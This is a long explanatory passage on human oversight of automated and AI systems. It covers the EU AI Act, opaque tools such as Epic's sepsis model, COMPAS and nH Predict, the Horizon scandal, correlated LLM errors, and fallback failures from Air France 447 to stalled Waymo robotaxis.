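The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

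An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which, according to Sánchez, include most AI medical devices. Hospitals and manufacturers can use the delay to find out whether their overseers catch errors.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, had criticised this approach before the Act became law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. For example, Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if a person reviews them, and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI.

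Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm. He wanted agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval before using it. He was writing about government, where an algorithm may help decide who goes to jail or receives benefits, but his demand for evidence applies just as well to hospitals.

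Defenders of Article 14 reply that it requires more than a human presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means, so human involvement alone seems enough to avoid the restriction. Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective. Someone who monitors a system and can really intervene may therefore protect people better than someone who approves every decision without thinking. The paper concedes that it is hard to say how effective the oversight must be.

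Other defenders have tried to specify what effective oversight requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Deskilling threatens access to knowledge, because a doctor may have all the data on the screen but no longer know what it means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that effective oversight must also reduce the risks that human intervention creates, represented by f in the calculation above.

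AI agents carry out many steps by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people should plan some of the oversight of these agents in advance, where reacting during the task would not be effective enough. This could help when a supervisor can't keep up, but someone still has to foresee what might go wrong.

These replies support the idea of oversight more than they support current practice. Green and the defenders agree that oversight has to work and that having a human present doesn't prove it does. A law can require a hospital to appoint a trained overseer with the authority to stop a system, but the experiments suggest that training and authority don't guarantee that this person will catch, say, 60% of the system's errors rather than 30%.

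### Who takes the blame?

When oversight fails, the person assigned to prevent the error can take the blame, even if they had little real control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites her argument in its critique of nominal oversight.

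Green similarly argues that agencies and software vendors can shift responsibility onto low-level staff. This is worrying because an organisation that can blame the supervisor has less reason to find out whether anyone could have caught the AI's mistakes.

It is sometimes fair to blame the person supervising an AI for its mistakes. The lawyers who filed invented citations could easily have checked them. A radiologist who, at the end of a long list of scans, overlooks a faint cancer that the AI also missed had a much harder error to catch. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same time and information would probably have caught the error. The experiments show that even very experienced people often would not have.

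Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation, but also for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part in a patient's care.

European law may soon move some of the burden back to manufacturers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers harm from defective products. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A patient harmed by a misleading AI would have a better chance of holding its maker responsible, and not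 only the doctor who trusted it.

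## What happens when hospitals, courts and agencies rely on systems they cannot inspect?

An institution that can't inspect a system may keep using a bad one for years. A person supervising an AI at least sees the case in front of them, but a hospital or court needs to know how the system performs over thousands of cases, and often nobody there can find out.

### Why can't they look inside?

A system is opaque when its users cannot find out why it gave a result. In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, and each calls for a different remedy.

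| Why the system is opaque | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The maker keeps its workings secret | A contract or court order that lets the buyer or an independent expert examine it, in confidence if necessary | Training the staff who use it |
| The institution lacks technical staff | Hiring statisticians, or sharing them with other institutions | Publishing code that nobody there can read |
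| The model is too complex for anyone to explain fully | Testing its results against what really happened, or choosing a simpler model | Publishing code that experts can't follow either |

Anyone who has a system's scores and knows how each case turned out can also check its accuracy, even if its workings are secret. This shows how often the system is wrong, but not why it gave a particular person their score. Knowing the error rate is often enough for a hospital, but a defendant facing prison has good reason to want an explanation of their own score.

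Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that ran their patient records. Only 61% of the hospitals using these models had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients.

### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The formula added up weighted facts from the patient's record and was simple enough for a statistician to read easily, but Epic kept it secret.

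Any hospital using Epic's sepsis model could have tested it without the formula, because the hospital had the model's scores and records of which patients developed sepsis. Researchers at the University of Michigan did so in 2021. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

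*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals. One likely reason for the poor results is that the formula included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, but hospitals can train the new one on their own patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same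 sites.

The sepsis warning system still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The comparison may also make the new version look better than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt doctors to do both. Only the new version could influence doctors this way, because the old one was by then running silently in the background. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

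In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It uses criminal records and answers to a long questionnaire to produce scores from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treated how the program weighted the answers as a trade secret.

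In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned that COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, had identified him as high risk. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the program's inputs for mistakes and that the judge would have given the same sentence without the score. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to let it decide a sentence, and required a written warning with each score. The warning had to mention that the method was secret and that nobody had yet completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin. A judge who reads this learns that the score might be unreliable,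 but not how unreliable. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had also been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief that might have helped.

Wisconsin could have compared past scores with later arrests, as journalists did elsewhere. In 2016, ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Mathematicians then showed that an imperfect score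 generally can't satisfy both standards of fairness when one group reoffends more often than the other.

That dispute was about what counts as fair, so seeing the formula would not have settled it. Loomis needed to know whether the score in his own file was right, which ProPublica's analysis of thousands of defendants couldn't show.

### Forecasting when a patient should go home

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest providers of these plans, has a sister company called naviHealth that makes a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million other patients, as Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

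Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families are suing. They allege that the insurer let a tool called nH Predict make decisions that its plan documents reserved for doctors and clinical staff. UnitedHealth denies this and says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

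The doctors and care coordinators had the skill to check the tool's forecast against each patient's condition and overrule it, but they may have had a strong reason not to. Potter cites reporting by the news site STAT, based on internal documents, that naviHealth had a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

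The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from the families' allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and about 90% of those appeals succeeded. On those numbers, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other 99,800 denials might include thousands of mistakes or very few.

A related figure has the same weakness. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited government inspectors' finding that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. The figure covers only refusals of admission, whereas Lokken's family complains that a stay was cut short.

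The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) had found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating several parts of the process at the time, so the rise can't be attributed to nH Predict.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what the company wanted from it and how its internal AI review board oversaw it. The company does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. The order reasonably suits the remaining claims, which depend on who made the decisions. It would be much less useful to someone trying to show that the forecasts were wrong.

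The court has not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and both sides until December 2027 to be ready for trial. In September, the District Court gave the families' experts more time and told both sides to propose new dates, so the case may take longer.

### The computer that courts believed

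In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon was ordinary software with no AI in it. Subpostmasters, who managed local branches, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed, and some of those shortfalls did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people, many of them for theft or false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

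Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had little chance of finding such evidence because Fujitsu kept the log of known errors. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

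The presumption is also mistaken because a system that is usually right can be wrong in a particular case. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software gets one account in 10,000 wrong. The software would still produce 52 false results a year. If 50 subpostmasters a year stole money, about half of the suspicious accounts would belong to innocent people.

The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* reported the first subpostmasters' stories in 2009. A group of 555 later sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once in 2024. In early 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

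The benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes frustration at how slowly the department is reviewing those cases. In October, the compensation advisory board worried that legal regulators lacked the powers to investigate the lawyers involved (Rose, 2026, *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*).

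### How institutions lose the ability to check

An institution can lose the ability to oversee its systems even if none of its staff lose any skill, for example when expertise moves to the vendor. Fujitsu's engineers understood Horizon, and the Post Office mostly had to ask them about it. The Finnish accounting firm described earlier was in a similar position when it had to call in consultants from the company that made its old software.

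Old procedures also disappear. A hospital that installs a sepsis alarm may retire the paper checklist its nurses used, stop teaching it to new staff and plan shifts on the assumption that the alarm works. An experienced nurse might still remember the checklist but have no form to record the results on and no colleague who would know how to act on them.

An institution that relies on a system may have nothing to compare it with. Wong and colleagues wanted to run two sepsis models silently on the same patients, so that neither could influence the doctors, but they couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A similar problem could affect a tool that forecasts how long patients need care. If an insurer stopped paying around the predicted day, many patients would leave then, and the records would make the forecast look accurate.

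Switching suppliers gets more expensive as staff learn a system, other software is connected to it and years of records build up in its format. This problem is known as vendor lock-in. The Post Office struggled to build a replacement for Horizon and was still paying Fujitsu to run it in 2025, more than five years after the High Court's judgment.

These problems make each other worse. To justify the cost of replacing a sepsis model, a hospital manager has to show that the model performs badly. Without a comparison, or anyone who could analyse one, the manager's only evidence is complaints from the wards.

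### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose two hospitals each misdiagnose 10% of patients with a certain condition. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of the patients who go to both will be misdiagnosed twice. If both hospitals follow the same model, that share could be 10%, and the second opinion would seem to confirm the first.

Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many institutions relying on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution but leave everyone worse off than if the institutions had judged independently. A hospital would sensibly buy the most accurate model available, and has little reason to consider whether its neighbours have bought it too.

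Researchers have measured how strongly the errors of LLMs coincide. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of the same model answer forecasting questions. If N forecasters are equally good and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Combining ten copies' answers was no more accurate than asking one copy.

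Buying AI models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of LLMs to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to coincide, even when different companies had made them.

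The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen LLM to pick the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each employer had picked independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the jobs, in which case the unanimous rejections were correct.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. A third is the right baseline only if every wrong answer is equally tempting. Many questions have one wrong answer that misleads most people too, so we would expect models to agree more than a third of the time even if they had nothing in common. The result also depends on which models and questions researchers choose. None of these experiments used patients' records or legal cases,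 so the figures can't be applied directly to hospitals or courts.

Institutions might be able to avoid some shared errors without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions about the same person, so two hospitals could deliberately choose different ones. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, though, this will get harder as LLMs improve.

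### People are opaque too

Judges and doctors can't fully explain their decisions either, and they are much harder to test. Wong and colleagues could score the patients in 227,091 hospital visits with two versions of a model and compare the results, which would be impractical to ask of a doctor. Sánchez points out that software gives the same output for the same input, whereas doctors reason less well when they are tired or interrupted.

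Removing an opaque system doesn't always improve decisions. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people recruited online who had read a short description of each defendant. Insurers can also refuse care without nH Predict. According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation hospitals in June 2024, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. A naviHealth declaration in the Lokken case states that the company does not use nH Predict for those hospitals.

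When someone finds a fault in shared software, one correction can reach every hospital that uses it. Retraining thousands of doctors to avoid the same mistake would take years.

Software gets audited only if someone has the data, the expertise and a reason to look. The Michigan test came three years after the release of Epic's first sepsis model, and the High Court's judgment came 20 years after Horizon was introduced. A judge's stated reasons give a defendant something to dispute on appeal, even though they may leave out what really influenced the sentence. Loomis had the judge's reasons for his sentence but no explanation of his COMPAS score.

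## What happens when the system fails or is switched off?

A fallback is an arrangement for people to do a system's work some other way when it fails. It requires enough people who can still do the task to take over the system's workload, a manual procedure that works with whatever is still running, and enough time to switch to it. A radiologist who reads scans very well without software is little help if 400 scans arrive each day and the radiologist can read 60, if the scans are on the server that has failed, or if a patient needs an answer in five minutes.

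Lost skill is only one reason an outage can do harm. In the best-documented hospital and robotaxi failures, missing information and too few people to help seem to have been the bigger problems.

### Air France flight 447

The standard example of an automated system returning control without warning comes from aviation. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

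The original fault was brief. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that the left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for about a minute at most. The airline had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, but neither co-pilot called for it. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose too far, so the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, but he didn't recognise the stall either.

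The BEA investigators concluded that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they knew the warning was coming. This taught them little about how close a cruising aircraft is to a stall, or about reacting to a surprise. The investigators also found that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills".

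These findings fit never-skilling better than deskilling, although people often cite the crash as a case of deskilling. The investigators did not show that the co-pilots had once been able to handle this situation and then lost the ability. An internal Air France safety report had found that some long-haul and newly trained pilots flew poorly, which could reflect either too little practice or weak training.

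The cockpit also made the problem harder to understand. The crew got no message that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so late in the flight it stopped while the stall was at its worst and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. With better training or clearer instruments, the pilots might have coped.

In May 2026, a Paris appeals court overturned an earlier acquittal and convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The court held the two companies solely responsible and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Airways reports that the court listed inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have been addressed sooner. The judgment did not make the pilots a "moral crumple zone",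 but the legal battle is likely to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

### When hospital computers go down

Hospitals usually have more time to react than a flight crew, but their outages can last for weeks. In June 2024, criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood testing for several large London hospitals. The disruption lasted months, and the two hospital groups hit hardest postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites reports of 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death.

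The surgeons in London still knew how to operate, but they lacked the blood tests they needed to do so safely, and more practice would not have replaced those tests.

Outages also kill patients, according to an American study by Neprash and colleagues that Straw and colleagues describe. It covered ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021, in which criminals locked hospitals' computers and demanded payment. Deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% while the systems were down. If 30 of every 1,000 patients would normally have died, about 41 died instead. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed 69 to 76 patients insured by Medicare, or about one a month.

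Some of the harm happens in hospitals whose computers still work. In another study in the review, Pham and colleagues looked at hospitals near one that had been attacked. Among patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the sample may have been very small. Lost skill is unlikely to explain the fall, because staff at these hospitals still had their own systems. Related research found that emergency departments near an attacked hospital received more ambulances and had longer waits.

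Most reports on outages compare care before and during the failure, which mixes the effect of losing the system with the effect of lost skill. Suppose nurses on a ward make mistakes with 2% of drug doses when their software works and 7% when it doesn't. Nurses who calculated doses by hand every week might still make mistakes with 5% during an outage, because they would be rushed and unable to see patients' records. The outage would then account for 3 of the 5 extra percentage points and lost skill for the other 2. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a second ward that lost the same software but whose nurses had kept in practice.

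Most of the harms that Straw and colleagues describe come from missing information or equipment. Cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory when their records disappeared. An expert may know the usual dose but not what a particular patient received last month. The clearest risk from lost skill is in intensive care, where computers often calculate doses and interpret trends in a patient's condition. Staff who rarely do this themselves could make more mistakes when the computers fail, but the review gives no measure of how many.

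These attacks mainly disabled records, laboratories and communications, not AI. A hospital that lost only its AI for reading images would still have the images and the people who used to read them. The Norwegian clinics described earlier kept working after they removed their colonoscopy software, and their experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed. A hospital could fare worse if it had cut its staff because the AI made each of them faster.

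### San Francisco's stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

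The city's transport agency later put figures on the disruption in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were operating in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo knew of 62 cases in which someone had to go and move the car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

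A stopped Waymo robotaxi delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the road to the electrical substation where the power cut had started, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m. The SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut itself.

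Remote workers can give a stopped car only limited help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer questions sent by the car, and its software can reject their advice. They don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. Some staff can also prompt a stopped car to move out of its lane at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo said in February 2026 that they had done so only in training (The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)). Waymo then had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

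That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. Suppose 20 workers each answer one request a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 25 arrive, a quarter more than the workers can handle, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. The real queue may have been harder to clear, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS points out that workers who treat each car separately may not be able to undo such a jam.

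Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Nobody had lost the skill to drive a Waymo through a dark junction, but the people who had it were not in the cars, and Waymo had too few remote workers to respond quickly to the cars' requests for help.

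Firefighters became part of the fallback without agreeing to it. When a Waymo blocks them, they first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car. If a remote worker can't move it, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. A car without a steering wheel, such as Tesla's Cybercab, would be harder to move this way. SFCTA reports that both the city and Waymo think the company relies too much on emergency crews to clear its cars.

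Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a power cut, so each car doesn't have to send a query about every dark traffic light (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent a repeat of that failure, but other failures have followed. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A company can't write instructions in advance for every emergency, so it still needs people who can reach the cars.

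A failure in China stopped more cars at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a suspected system failure and said nobody was hurt (Caixin Global, 2026), but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of cars being hit from behind. The passengers had no role in the fallback, whereas the driver of a Level 3 car gets a request to take over. If the fault lay in software or a network that all the cars shared, remote advice may not have helped much either.

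### Outages in law

Delays to legal work caused by outages of AI or research services are hard to estimate. A law firm that loses its research tool for an afternoon has no general duty to tell anyone, and its lawyers may work late to catch up.

Failures of court computers are more visible. In October 2023, a cyberattack took the Kansas state courts' systems offline, and courts in all but one of the state's 105 counties went back to paper for weeks. Clerks could still accept filings by hand, so cases continued, though more slowly. The outage tested whether courts could manage without electronic records, but not whether lawyers could research the law without an LLM.

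Lawyers often have more time than doctors or pilots to adjust when an AI system fails, because a judge can extend a deadline. They can also switch to a rival AI product, which lets the work continue even if no one has kept the skill to do it without AI. The risk is greater during a hearing, when a judge asks about a case that the lawyer knows only from an AI summary.

### Errors that nobody notices

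A blackout makes it obvious that people need the fallback. But if a system keeps running and gets slightly worse, staff may not use the fallback, even when they have the skill, enough people, a procedure and plenty of time.

A small fault that lasts a long time can do more harm than a brief outage. In a hospital that handles 100 cases a day, an outage that raises the error rate by 10 percentage points for two days would cause 20 extra errors, while a fault that raises it by 1 point for a year would cause 365.

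The smaller rise is also hard to detect. If the error rate rose from 2% to 3%, a hospital would have to recheck about 1,400 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Rechecking five cases a day, it would need about nine months. Comparing results with a neighbouring hospital might not help if both use the same model.

Equipment can also give a wrong reading that looks normal. Straw and colleagues collected Reddit posts about cyberattacks. In one, a member of staff said a monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's, and nobody had realised for some time. The baby reportedly died. The post is anonymous and the details are unconfirmed, but the account is plausible, because a steady heartbeat would not prompt staff to check on the baby the way a blank screen would.

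Lost skill may matter more in a gradual failure than in a blackout. A nurse who estimates each dose before looking at the screen has a chance of noticing when the software's answer is ten times too high. If nobody on the ward can make that estimate any more, the hospital may not find out that it needs a fallback until patients have been harmed.

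## Does it matter if a skill disappears?

Losing a skill often does no harm, because people may never need it again and a machine may do the work better. The case for letting a skill go is strongest where the system replacing it is nearly always available and non-experts can count its failures. The case is weakest where people need the old skill to catch the system's mistakes.

### Skills that nobody misses

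Tanner reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry about colleagues who couldn't open an abdomen, but his worry faded because the technology improved. Surgeons can now handle many complications without going back to open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection. Some patients may still need open surgery, but a region might need only a few surgeons who can do it.

In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) compare medical AI to the calculator, which freed mathematicians for harder problems. They expect doctors to spend more time on complex procedures, on patients and on overseeing AI. They argue that deskilling becomes a real concern only once AI does a task entirely by itself. But deskilling seems more concerning when a doctor shares the task with an AI, because the doctor needs the skill to notice errors, whereas nobody needs it if a machine reliably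 does the whole task.

Warnings about lost skills have a poor record. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, trace them back to Socrates, who feared that writing would make people forgetful. They think this history should make us less confident in new warnings, but that AI differs from writing and printing because it can replace people's reasoning rather than store and spread it. A calculator user still has to know what to calculate, and AI can increasingly decide that too.

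### More cancers found with less reading

MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial mentioned earlier, provides some of the best evidence that AI can improve on established medical practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious spots and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

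AI support in mammography screening cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers found between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
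| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of known cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rise of up to 20%. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer.

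AI-supported screening found about 74 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred (82 compared with 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. If AI finds cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer of them.

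Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial supports having radiologists do less reading, but not letting them lose the skill, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also can't show how well radiologists would do if they had trained on far fewer mammograms.

Screening for diabetic eye disease comes closer to not needing the doctor's skill. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. A clinic with no eye specialist has no specialist skill to lose by using such software, and its patients might otherwise go unscreened.

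### Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It found that the robotaxis had 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers, eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports.

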